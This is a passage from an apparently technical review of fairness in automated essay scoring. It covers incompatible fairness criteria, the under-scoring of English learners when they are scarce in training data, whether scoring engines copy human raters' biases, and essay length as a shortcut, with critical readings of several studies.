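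Chouldechova works with yes-or-no decisions, using an identity that holds within any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For an exam, $p$ is the share of students who deserve to pass, FPR is the share of undeserving students who pass, FNR is the share of deserving students who fail, and PPV is the share of passes that are deserved. If $p$ differs between groups, at least one of the other three must differ too. The two engines below each score 300 students per group.

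| Engine | Group | Deserve to pass | Deserving students who pass | Undeserving students who pass | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable passes | First | 180 | 144 | 36 | 30% | 80% |
| Equally reliable passes | Second | 120 | 96 | 24 | 13% | 80% |
| Equal error rates | First | 180 | 144 | 24 | 20% | 86% |
| Equal error rates | Second | 120 | 96 | 36 | 20% | 73% |

Both engines pass 80% of deserving students in each group. With the first engine, an undeserving student is more than twice as likely to pass in the first group as in the second. The second engine removes that difference, but an employer then has more reason to doubt a pass from the second group than one from the first.

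Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that testing specialists in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that some of those early definitions are identical to ones now used in machine learning.

### From pass or fail to a six-point scale

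Almost all of the conflict remains when scores are graded. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives a general version for two criteria, separation and sufficiency. Separation requires students with the same true score to have the same distribution of machine scores in every group. Sufficiency requires students with the same machine score to have the same distribution of true scores in every group. Both can hold only if the groups have identical distributions of scores, or if some combination of true score and machine score never occurs.

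That exception rarely helps with essays, even though a machine will hardly ever give a 6 to an essay that deserves a 1. Suppose the machine gives a 3 to some essays that deserve a 2 and to some that deserve a 3. If both criteria hold, the share of English learners must be the same among essays that deserve a 2 as among those that deserve a 3, because both shares must equal the share among essays that the machine scored 3. If the machine confuses neighbouring scores all along the scale, the share must be the same at every score, so both groups must have the same distribution of deserved scores. The groups can differ only if the machine never puts an essay on the wrong side of some boundary, such as the one between 3 and 4, and even then they can differ only in the proportion of their students on each side.

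*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends the incompatibility proofs to outcomes with more than two categories.

The conflict may still be too small to matter. When average scores follow straight lines, as in the invented exam, a machine that gives equal work equal scores has a calibration gap of:

$$(1 - \rho^2) \times \text{true gap between the groups}$$

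Here $\rho$ is the correlation between machine scores and true quality within each group. In the invented exam, $\rho^2$ is 0.8, which gives the 0.12 in the table. If $\rho^2$ were 0.9 and the groups were 0.2 points apart, the gap would be 0.02 points, which few schools would notice. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) therefore argues for balancing the two criteria instead of abandoning one. Matsui Smola and Smola agree that approximate fairness is possible, but prove that no finite checklist can certify a system as fair, because groups that satisfy every criterion on it can still differ in some other way.

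### Which criterion suits which use?

According to *Educational Measurement*, fairness under the American testing standards depends partly on whether a score is valid for its intended use. Validity for that use is a sensible basis for choosing a fairness test.

In classroom feedback, equal work should get equal scores, and errors should be no larger for one group than for another. A teacher uses the score to decide what one student should practise next, so errors that cancel out across the class still matter. Shrinkage is harmful here because an essay that deserves a 1 would get 1.38 on average, making a struggling writer seem to need less help. Calibration matters less, since the teacher has the essay and can overrule the score.

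School accountability depends on averages, so the most relevant measures are each group's SMD and the change in the mean score gap. Random errors of half a point per student shift the average of a school with 100 test-takers by only about 0.05 points, but shrinkage does not average out. If a state replaced its human raters with the engine that shrinks scores towards the overall mean, it would report that the gap had fallen from 0.6 to 0.48 even if no student's writing had improved.

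Certification is harder because candidates and employers want different things. Candidates want the same chance of passing as anyone equally competent, and employers want a pass to mean the same whoever holds it. Average scores are a poor guide to whether either group gets what it wants. If scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is 4, the engine that narrows the average score gap between English learners and other students lowers the pass rate of English learners from 10.5% under human scoring to 6.7%, and that of other students from 23.7% to 16.8%, which is a smaller proportional drop.

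For certification, equal error rates around the pass mark, measured against true quality, seem a better priority than calibration. The engine in the invented exam is perfectly calibrated because it gives English learners lower scores for the same work, and an exam board would struggle to defend that to a candidate who failed by a tenth of a point. The board should still publish how reliable a pass is in each group.

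Some would dispute that ranking. Chouldechova notes that calibration is a widely accepted fairness standard in educational testing, where a calibrated test is considered free from predictive bias. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) calls separation "a fundamentally unhelpful fairness criterion", arguing that forcing equality among people with the same outcome can be counterproductive. These arguments are strongest when a score predicts a future outcome, such as a student's college grades. An essay already exists when the machine scores it, so it is reasonable to ask whether equally good essays got equal scores.

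A more radical objection is that formal criteria are the wrong place to start. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that imposing popular fairness criteria on college admissions can produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen by a policy designed for those goals. This gives a college good reason to think beyond parity when it decides whom to admit, but weaker reason to change how an engine scores an essay. The college can take a student's circumstances into account later, and it will do that better with an accurate score.

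## What happens when a group is scarce in the training data?

Some groups write few of the responses used to train a scoring engine. English learners write about 15% of the answers on the California Science Test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *BRIDGE the Gap* that human raters gave high scores to only 3.76% of those answers, so high-scoring answers by English learners make up less than 1% of all responses. At those rates, a training set of 10,000 answers would include about 56 high-scoring answers by English learners.

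### How a small group loses influence

Training adjusts an engine's weights to reduce its loss, which is its average error over all the training responses. Wang and colleagues split this average by group:

$$L = \frac{n_{\text{EL}}}{n}\,L_{\text{EL}} + \frac{n_{\text{other}}}{n}\,L_{\text{other}}$$

Here $L_{\text{EL}}$ is the average loss on English learners' responses, $L_{\text{other}}$ is the average loss on everyone else's, and the fractions are the two groups' shares of the data. At each step, the algorithm changes the weights in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest, so each group influences the change in proportion to its share. Suppose a change would raise the loss on English learners' responses by 5 units and lower the loss on the others by 1 unit. If English learners' responses are 15% of the data, the average loss still falls by 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so the algorithm makes the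 change.

Such conflicts arise only when the same feature of the writing is associated with different scores in the two groups. If a correct explanation of evaporation earns a point no matter who writes it, the other students' answers also help train the engine to score the learners' answers.

Grammar is a likely source of conflict on a science test. Suppose the raters score only the science. Among other students, grammatical errors often come from people who rushed, so each error goes with a science score 0.3 points lower. Among English learners, errors have no connection with the science score. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the number of errors has the same average and spread in both groups. An engine with a single weight for errors would then settle on:

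$$0.85 \times (-0.3) + 0.15 \times 0 = -0.255$$

A learner whose answer has four errors would score about one point lower than a learner whose equally good answer has none.

### Share and number

Doubling this training set would not help, because the compromise depends on the learners' share of the data. If they wrote half the responses, the weight would be −0.15 and four errors would lower the score by 0.6 points.

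A neural engine doesn't have to compromise in this way. It can learn that "there is no cars" doesn't indicate weak science, even if a missing full stop does. It needs enough examples to learn this, so the number of learners' responses matters more than their share of the training data. Suppose a particular phrasing appears in 5% of learners' answers, and the scores of otherwise similar answers have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The table shows how precisely an engine could estimate the effect of that phrasing on the score.

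| Learners' responses in training data | Responses with the phrasing | Standard error of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.22 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.10 points |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 0.02 points |

With 200 responses, the engine will score many phrasings wrongly, some too high and some too low. This makes learners' scores noisier, though their average may be right. But developers also limit how closely an engine fits its training data, for instance by stopping training early, so ten examples of a phrasing may barely affect the weights. The engine will then score the phrasing like the most similar wording in other students' writing. If that wording usually appears in weak answers, learners who use the phrasing will systematically lose marks. With 30,000 responses, neither problem has to occur.

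All this assumes that the groups write differently enough for an engine to detect, and they do. Wang and colleagues took answers with the same human score, converted them to numbers with BERT (Google's 2018 neural language model), and trained a simple classifier to tell learners' answers from the rest. Given one answer from each group, it would rank them correctly 79% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020) found that a simple classifier could also infer applicants' gender and household income from college admissions essays with high accuracy.

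Answers with equal scores can differ in content, because two students can each get one point out of two for different parts of the answer. Wang and colleagues reason that such answers should have comparable content, and so conclude that the difference between the two groups' answers is one of style. But if learners tend to get their point for the observation and other students for the explanation, a classifier could pick up that difference too.

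### The California science experiment

The most direct test of share and number is by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*. They trained BERT engines on middle-school students' answers to 21 California science items. For each item, they built four training sets of equal size:

- English learners' responses only
- other students' responses only
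- a mix in realistic proportions
- a mix with equal numbers from each group

The items fell into three tiers, with about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 responses from English learners. Guo and colleagues compared the engines' accuracy, meaning the share of responses that an engine scored the same as the human raters did. For each engine, they also compared the gap in mean score between English learners and other students with the same gap in the human scores.

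The experiment found no bias and no distortion of the gap in the upper two tiers, but possible concerns in the tier with 200 responses. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that 1,000 responses from a group are enough for a testing programme.

One problem is that Guo and colleagues tested accuracy on a mixed set of responses, only about 15% of which came from English learners. If an engine's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for learners and stayed the same for everyone else, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points.

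The middle tier also has too few items for an exact test to find a significant distortion, however large. Guo and colleagues compared the gaps with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two gaps on each item and checks whether the differences tend to go in one direction. The middle tier has five items, so the differences can go up or down in 32 combinations. Even if all five go the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

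The paper also gives two different item counts for the other tiers. According to the abstract, the largest tier has ten items and the smallest has six, but the methods section has these the other way round, and the reported p-values fit the methods section. If that version is right, the lowest possible p-values are:

| English learners' responses per item | Items | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
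| About 30,000 | 6 | 0.031 |
| About 1,000 | 5 | 0.0625 |
| About 200 | 10 | 0.002 |

In the largest tier, the result would be significant only if all six items went in the same direction, whereas the smallest tier could have some exceptions and still reach significance. The test was therefore most likely to detect a problem in the tier that raised concerns, and the contrast between tiers may be partly due to the number of items as well as the number of responses.

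The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the learners' share of the training data from the effect of the number of their responses. Within a tier, the four training sets are the same size, so raising the learners' share from 15% to 50% also more than triples the number of their responses. Because no set can be larger than the one made up only of learners, the realistic mix, at 15%, would have at most about 4,500, 150 or 30 of their responses, depending on the tier, which is far fewer than the tier's label suggests. Comparing tiers changes the number at a fixed share, but it also changes the items.

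The strangest result comes from the smallest tier, where human scores had a gap of 0.49 points between learners and other students. The engine trained only on learners' responses reduced the gap to 0.14 points, but its accuracy was only 0.54. Guo and colleagues say they can't explain why the gap shrinks.

Shrinkage towards the mean is a plausible explanation for the narrower gap. An engine that kept 29% of each answer's distance from the average would reduce a gap of 0.49 to 0.14. An engine trained on 200 learners' answers would probably give few high scores, because it would have few high-scoring examples. If 3.76% of those answers were high-scoring, as in Wang and colleagues' data from the same test, there would be about eight. Strong answers from other students would then lose the most marks, and the gap would narrow without any learner getting a more accurate score.

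### Training on one group only

Leaving a group out of the training data altogether should produce the clearest effects. Latif, Zhai and Liu (2023) tried this with gender in *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness*. For six science tasks, they trained BERT and GPT-3.5 on boys' answers, girls' answers or both. Training on one gender made no significant difference to accuracy, but they conclude that it widened the gap between boys and girls and made the scores less fair.

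The paper's evidence for the wider gap is weak. The single-gender engines had average gaps of 0.107 (BERT) and 0.115 (GPT-3.5), and the paper gives the human gap as 0.98. If that figure is correct, the engines cut the gap by almost 90%. If it is a misprint for 0.098, they widened it by about 0.01 to 0.02 points. The paper gives two different human gaps for the mixed test data, 0.032 in the BERT results and 0.074 in the GPT-3.5 results, although human scores shouldn't depend on the engine. Different versions of the paper also describe the data differently, which makes these figures harder to check.

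The results for equalized odds are more consistent. Latif and colleagues took the larger of two differences between boys and girls, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate:

| Training data | BERT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both genders | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| Boys only | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| Girls only | 0.074 | 0.074 |

All six figures are far above the paper's limit of 0.01 for a fair engine, but that limit was unrealistic for samples this small. Each task had about 230 test responses. If half came from each gender, an engine with a true positive rate of 80% for both would still show an average difference of about 0.04 on a single task by chance, even if every response counted towards that rate.

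Mixed training gave the best results for both models. But the mixed training sets had 909 to 1,148 responses, while the boys-only sets had 342 to 364 and the girls-only sets had 448 to 478. An engine trained on two or three times as much data should make fewer errors for everyone, which would usually bring the two groups' error rates closer together. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of including both genders from the effect of having more data.

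Schaller and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of German school essays. Their collection has 4,589 argumentative essays by 1,839 students, who also took a cognitive ability test that used shapes instead of words. They trained some engines on essays by students in the top or bottom quarter on that test, and others on a sample of similar size from all four quarters. Each engine had to decide whether an essay contained a given element, such as an introduction or a warrant, which links evidence to a claim. The table shows how well the BERT engines agreed with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as QWK does but counts all disagreements equally.

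| Element | All training data | Mixed sample | Top quarter only | Bottom quarter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Conclusion | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Major claim | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Position | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Warrant | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

In one experiment, the number of training essays affected agreement more than which part of the ability range they came from. Cutting the training data to about a quarter lowered average agreement by 0.12, and taking that quarter from one end of the ability range lowered it by only another 0.03 or 0.04. With an older type of engine based on word counts, taking the quarter from one end did not consistently lower agreement, which averaged 0.35 for the mixed sample, 0.32 for the top quarter and 0.38 for the bottom quarter.

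These averages include students like those in the training set, so they could hide a loss for the rest. When Schaller and colleagues broke the results down by ability, they found such a loss for introductions. The word-count engines trained on the top and bottom quarters each did best on students from their own training quarter. But agreement on major claims was fairly stable across the four groups. On positions, almost every engine did worse with the most able students, including some engines trained on those students' essays.

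The abstract's claim of "very low accuracy for students outside the training set" is too sweeping. If the test essays were spread evenly over the ability range, three-quarters came from outside the training group, and an engine that did very badly on those could not have reached 0.83 overall on major claims.

All of Schaller and colleagues' engines stayed within their lenient $R^2$ limit of 0.1. The largest value for cognitive ability was 0.036, from the word-count engine that learned to detect positions from top-quarter essays. This engine passed the fairness check even though its agreement with the annotators was 0.02 and its errors all went in the same direction, which means it must have given nearly every essay the same verdict.

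### Why strong writers in a small group are most exposed

Newer studies look less at a group's average score and more at its best writers. Wang and colleagues argue that scarcity causes "bias amplification", which they define as an increase in the gap between the two groups' rates of high scores when an engine replaces human raters. They show that this increase equals:

$$(\text{FP}_{\text{other}} - \text{FP}_{\text{EL}}) + (\text{FN}_{\text{EL}} - \text{FN}_{\text{other}})$$

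FP is the share of all a group's responses that the engine wrongly scores high, and FN is the share of all its responses that deserve a high score but don't get one. Wang and colleagues expect both brackets to be positive. The engine learns what high-scoring answers look like mainly from students outside the group, so it should be too generous to answers that sound like theirs and too harsh on strong answers that don't.

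The first expectation is reasonable, but the second bracket often can't be positive. Only 3.76% of learners' responses are high-scoring, so false negatives (FN) can't exceed 3.76% of their responses, even if the engine misses every high-scoring one. The following example uses that figure, with invented values for the rest.

| | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| High scores from human raters | 3.8% | 15.0% |
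| Share of those that the engine misses | 60% | 30% |
| FN | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| FP | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| High scores from the engine | 2.5% | 13.5% |

The engine misses strong English learners twice as often as other strong students. Yet by the paper's measure it slightly reduces bias, because the gap narrows from 11.2 percentage points to 11.0. A school that wanted to protect its strong English learners would do better to check how often the engine misses them.

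Wang and colleagues also have experimental evidence that scarcity is part of the cause. Adding synthetic strong answers in the style of English learners to the training data reduced the under-scoring of real ones about as much as adding real answers did.

Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, found under-scoring even in a group that wasn't especially small. They combined ASAP 2.0 with about 6,500 essays written entirely by English learners, so that second-language writers produced almost a third of the 30,778 essays. They then trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, two neural models newer than BERT. Among essays that human raters had placed in the top fifth of the scale, DeBERTa-v3 scored second-language writers 0.103 lower than native speakers, relative to the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about half a point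 on a six-point scale. With RoBERTa the difference was 0.203, or about a full point.

Fan and Yun gave each second-language essay about 6.5 times as much weight in training, which reduced the difference by only 8.7%. If the extra weight applied to all the second-language essays, they made up about 75% of the total loss, so the engine should have been learning mainly from them. The group's small share of the data can't explain much of the under-scoring here.

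The problem may be a scarcity of high-scoring essays within the group. An engine that can recognise second-language writing, and was trained mostly on modest scores for it, will pull an unusually good essay towards that modest average. Increasing the weight of every second-language essay does nothing to discourage this, because the ratio of strong essays to weak ones stays the same. The scarcity also means that a group's total number of responses can be misleading. If 3.76% of learners' responses are high-scoring, 1,000 responses contain about 38 strong ones, and 30,000 contain about 1,130.

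Two other explanations need ruling out. Random error in human scores can produce a false gap of this kind, but at roughly the level of agreement between ASAP 2.0's raters, a false gap of half a point would require the two groups' averages to be about two points apart on the six-point scale. The merged data are a bigger concern because the added collection has its own scores for English proficiency, and a score in its top fifth may not represent the same quality as one in the top fifth of ASAP 2.0. An engine that could tell the collections apart might learn a different scale for each, which could explain some of the apparent bias.

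Fan and Yun instead blame long, complex sentences, which they think the engine mistakes for errors. They looked at 214 second-language essays that the ordinary engine under-scored and their own method scored higher. These averaged 21.8 words per sentence, compared with 16.2 for all second-language essays. But an essay needs a fairly good human score to count as under-scored, and better writers may write longer sentences. A comparison with equally good essays that the engine scored correctly would be more convincing.

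### Scarcity before the scoring data

In Fan and Yun's experiment, switching from RoBERTa to DeBERTa-v3 halved the under-scoring on the same essays and human scores. Reweighting the essays helped far less. So part of the problem is probably that the language model developers start from handles some groups' writing better than others', even before it sees any scored essays.

Some tests of language technology may make this worse. Arthurs and Alvero (2020), in *Whose truth is the ground truth*, used college admissions essays to study word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. They found that common methods of evaluating these vectors favour the language of high-income students. Schaller and colleagues cite the work as a study of an essay-scoring system that favoured these students, but the paper's summary describes a bias in the evaluation methods.

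The distinction matters because developers use such evaluations to decide which model to build on. If a test treats high-income students' usage as correct, a developer who picks the top-scoring model may put low-income students at a disadvantage from the start. Collecting more scored essays from low-income students could help the engine adapt, but the developer would not learn that a different starting model might have needed fewer of them.

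## Do scoring systems copy the biases of human raters?

Extra training essays from an underrepresented group help an engine only if human raters scored them fairly. In the hypothetical exam where true quality averages 2.6 among English learners and 3.2 among other students, suppose the raters take 0.3 points off every English learner's essay. Training on equal numbers of essays from each group doesn't remove this penalty and gives the engine more examples of it.

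Measures of agreement with human raters can't detect bias that an engine has copied from those raters, and an engine that copies it scores higher on them. The table compares two imaginary engines that both judge quality perfectly. One reports the true quality, and the other takes 0.3 points off learners' essays, as the raters do.

| Engine | QWK with human scores | SMD for English learners | Penalty for learners' essays |
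|---|---|---|---|
| Reports true quality | 0.885 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Copies the raters | 0.906 | 0 | 0.3 |

If human raters score learners too low, an audit that compares engine scores with human scores would wrongly show that a fair engine favours learners, while an engine that copies the raters' bias would pass. Adding a second human score wouldn't help if both raters share that bias.

### Which habits can an engine copy?

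A scoring engine usually receives only the text, so it matters whether raters react to who the student is or to how the student writes.

Researchers can test for the first kind of bias by putting different names on the same text. For *Judging Students' Texts in a Digital Research Tool*, Strahl, Kilian and Möller (2025) asked German trainee teachers to score six short newspaper reports by ninth- and tenth-graders. In one experiment, 117 trainees saw boys' and girls' names. In the other, 127 saw girls' names that were typically German or typically Turkish. On a scale from 1 to 5, texts with girls' names scored 0.14 points higher on average than texts with boys' names, and texts with Turkish names scored 0.04 points lower than texts with German names. Neither difference was statistically significant.

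These results don't rule out bias. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.14 points for the effect of a Turkish name, so a penalty of a fifth of a point is possible. Medium-quality texts averaged 3.24 with a girl's name and 2.80 with a boy's, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. That finding needs to be replicated, because it came from an exploratory analysis and weak and strong texts showed no such difference. The earlier experiments that Strahl and colleagues review also had conflicting results on whether gender and migration background affect teachers' judgments.

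Raters also appear to react to features of the writing that they should ignore. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation affected the scores trainee teachers gave, even though they had been explicitly told to grade only the content. A scoring engine can copy this habit in full without any information about who wrote the essay, because the errors are in the text.

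A bias triggered by a name is harder for an engine to copy. With a training set balanced between learners and other students, the engine that best predicts the raters' scores deducts 0.3 points times the probability that the writer is a learner. If the text gives no clue, that probability is one half, so every student loses 0.15 points and the engine treats the groups equally. If the engine can identify the group correctly 60% of the time, learners lose 0.156 points on average and other students 0.144, a difference of only 4% of the raters' 0.3-point bias. At 87.5% accuracy, the engine would copy 56% of the bias.

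An engine that receives the student's group as an input could copy all of the human raters' bias. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) added each student's gender, race or ethnicity, disability status, economic disadvantage and English-learner status to the ASAP 2.0 text given to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. QWK fell from 0.727 to 0.656, and the engine's errors were similar across groups in 12 of 19 comparisons, down from 15.

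If raters had scored equally good essays differently by group, these labels should have improved agreement. But useless labels shouldn't have reduced it this much. Ch'ng and Chua chose the training settings for the text-only engine and reused them for the engine with labels, so the drop in agreement may come from poor training. The experiment is a good reason not to add labels in this way, but it is weak evidence about whether the raters were biased.

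### Copying, enlarging and adding a gap

A scoring engine copies a gap between two groups if their average scores differ by the same amount as under human scoring. It enlarges the gap if the averages differ by more, and creates one if they differ for groups that human raters scored alike.

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, tested whether automated scoring widens the gaps between groups in human scores. They trained XLNet, a neural language model that accepts longer texts than BERT, on essays from PERSUADE, a public collection by American students in grades 6 to 12. On 10,356 test essays, its QWK with the human scores was 0.864. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. Both differences were statistically significant and in the same direction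 as the gaps in the human scores, so Kwako and Ormerod concluded that XLNet slightly magnified those gaps.

Random rater error could explain part of this, because it creates a false difference equal to the human gap times the share of score variance due to error. Two PERSUADE raters agree with a QWK of 0.745, so if the final score were as reliable as their average, about 15% of its variance would be error. The table assumes a standard deviation of about one point, which makes the columns comparable.

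| Comparison | Gap in human scores | XLNet's difference at equal human scores | Expected from rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Black and white students | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic and white students | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Asian and white students | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other students | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
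| English learners and other students | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Students with and without disabilities | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Rater error could explain more than half of the significant differences for gender and race, and all of the difference for English learners. The results for single tasks are more worrying, because XLNet gave English learners lower scores than other students with the same human score on each of the 11 tasks with results for every group. The average shortfall was 0.21 standard deviations, about twice what rater error would produce. These estimates are imprecise, and none was significant on its own.

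The engines probably copied the gaps in average scores and enlarged them very little, because engines also pull scores towards the middle. If XLNet's score rises by 0.86 points for each human point, the gap between girls and boys would grow from 0.23 to about 0.26, and the gap between English learners and other students from 0.66 to about 0.67.

Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether XLNet's internal states contain information about the student's group. They froze the trained engine and replaced its last layer with one that predicts group membership instead of a score. Cohen's kappa was below 0.4 on nearly all tasks and at most 0.28 for gender, but it reached 0.75 for English learners on a task about distance learning. With two groups of equal size, a kappa of 0.2 means guessing correctly 60% of the time, and a kappa of 0.75 means 87.5%. So for most groups, XLNet could copy little of a bias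 triggered by names alone.

The test has two limits. Internal states that represent essay quality will predict group membership to some extent, simply because the groups' average scores differ. And, as Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge, an engine can contain information about group membership without that information affecting the scores.

Evidence from younger English learners also suggests that scoring systems copy human raters' biases. Wilson and Huang (2024), in *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners*, studied 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5 who used MI Write, a classroom writing tool. They compared how well its scores and human scores predicted results on a state writing test and a writing test designed for English learners. The two kinds of score predicted English learners' results about equally well, but both were less closely related to the state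 test for English learners than for other students. From this, they conclude that the engine reproduces the human raters' biases and adds none of its own.

"Bias" may be too strong a word, because a weaker relationship doesn't mean that learners' scores are too low. Their essay scores may be less reliable, or the state test may measure these learners poorly.

An engine can also add random error. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested PEG, the modern version of Project Essay Grade, on 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders. PEG's agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.69 for English learners and 0.80 for other students. On a scale from 6 to 30, its average error, regardless of direction, was 0.69 points larger for English learners. When human scores were equal, PEG's scores did not differ significantly between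 the groups. PEG was therefore less accurate for English learners, but the study doesn't show that it marked them down.

The design of a scoring engine can also create bias. *Using automated analysis to assess middle school students' competence with scientific argumentation* describes engines that score parts of an argument separately, such as the claim and the evidence, and then combine the results. This worked better than scoring the whole response at once, but on some items the scores showed bias between English learners and other students.

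### Essay length as a shortcut

Scoring software can easily copy human raters' habit of rewarding length because it can count words exactly. Most studies in an earlier review cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and human scores. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since it takes space to develop an argument.

Fleckenstein and colleagues tested whether length matters beyond language ability, using 2,389 English essays by upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to write. English proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variance in the human scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. Raters may have been rewarding length itself, but longer essays may also reflect writing skills that the proficiency measures missed, since those measures were based on grades, reading and listening tests,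 and students' views of their own writing.

Fleckenstein and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 84 trainee teachers scored short and long essays that experts had given the same scores. The trainees preferred the shorter essays, though length would have made no difference if they had the same habits as the experts. Among essays the experts had scored 2, the trainees gave the short ones an average of 2.33 and the long ones 1.49. They may have been put off by the larger number of errors in a long, weak essay. Or the experts may have been too generous to long essays, so that a long essay with a 2 was worse than a short one with the same score. Fleckenstein and colleagues consider it implausible that inexperienced trainees are less biased than trained experts, but the experiment can't rule this out.

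Whether a scoring engine should use length depends on the task. Length is a reasonable sign of fluency in a timed essay, especially one in a foreign language. It is a poor sign of quality in an email, which should be brief, or in work without a time limit. Even in a timed essay, making the same point three times adds length without improving the argument.

Length also differs between groups, and these differences don't always match the differences in human scores. The table uses the averages that Kwako and Ormerod report for PERSUADE. The last column applies the length term from Rangel and Davalos's formula, 1.39 times the natural logarithm of the word count, to each group's average length.

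| Comparison | Average words | Gap in human scores | Gap from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 432 and 404 | +0.23 | +0.09 |
| Black and white students | 393 and 427 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Asian and white students | 504 and 427 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other students | 367 and 446 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| English learners and other students | 374 and 421 | −0.66 | −0.16 |

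An engine that relied on length alone would narrow most of these gaps and create a new one in favour of Asian students, whose essays are the longest. Essay length may be why XLNet scored Asian students slightly higher than white students who had the same human score.

*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared a feature-based engine, a neural engine and a hybrid of the two at scoring how well students used evidence from a text. *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* (Wang, Matsumura and colleagues, 2022), which summarises the results, reports that the data were 735 essays from sixth-grade classes in a Maryland district, about 48% of them by boys, 68% by Black students and 55% by students from low-income families.

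Each engine had different biases. The hybrid seemed fairest, with a problem only in how accurately it scored boys and girls. These results are a weak basis for ranking the three types of engine, because three engines, three fairness measures and three student characteristics make 27 comparisons, and one or two could show a bias by chance.

Gender bias was the most common problem across engines and measures. Boys wrote significantly shorter essays, and when Litman and colleagues removed word count as a feature, the scores became fairer by gender but less accurate, meaning that they agreed less with human raters. This drop in agreement is consistent with two explanations. The raters may have given too much credit for length, in which case an engine that ignores length would agree with them less even if its scores were better. Or length may have been a fair sign of how well students used evidence,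 so the engine lost useful information.

### Is a matching gap bias or a real difference?

When an engine exactly reproduces a gap between groups in human scores, the scores can't show whether the gap is fair. English learners may well write weaker English essays on average, but raters may also mark them down for reasons unrelated to the rubric. Kwako and Ormerod therefore claim only that XLNet was biased relative to human scores, and accept that it could be fairer than the raters in absolute terms.

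Later performance could help to decide. An analyst could fit:

$$\text{later result} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{essay score} + \gamma_g + \varepsilon$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the difference in later results between groups with the same essay score. If English learners later do better than other students with the same score, their essay scores were probably too low.

Random rater error can hide such a bias. In the hypothetical exam with fair raters, learners' essays are on average 0.12 points worse than those of other students with the same human score, so learners should do slightly worse later. If the raters also took 0.15 points off every learner's essay, the two effects would cancel out, and learners would do as well later as other students with the same score. The raters would then look fair, so the analyst has to correct for random error before drawing a conclusion.

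The later result also has to be free of the same bias. A state writing test, like the one Wilson and Huang used, may reward the same grammar and length that the original raters did. Course grades often come from teachers who know the student. Differential item functioning doesn't use later results, but it needs a set of questions known to be fair. According to Kwako and Ormerod, no public essay collection had such a set in 2024.

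An experiment could test more directly whether raters are biased against a way of writing. Researchers could correct the grammar in English learners' science answers without changing the content, then ask new raters to score both versions without knowing who wrote them. If the corrected answers scored higher, the raters would be penalising language on a science test. The same result on an English test could be fair, because grammar may be part of the rubric.

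## How do general-purpose language models score different groups?

When a scoring engine turns out to be biased, an auditor can look for the cause in its training essays, for example by counting how many came from English learners or asking new raters to rescore some of them. An auditor has much less to examine with a general-purpose LLM, because outsiders can't inspect the text its developer trained it on. The wording of the user's prompt can also raise or lower every score.

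A student's background can affect the score in two ways. In blind scoring, the model receives only the essay, so background matters only through the way the student writes. In other cases, the prompt also describes the student, for example as Black or as a pupil at a private school. A school can delete this description, but the student's writing style can still affect the score.

### Overall severity

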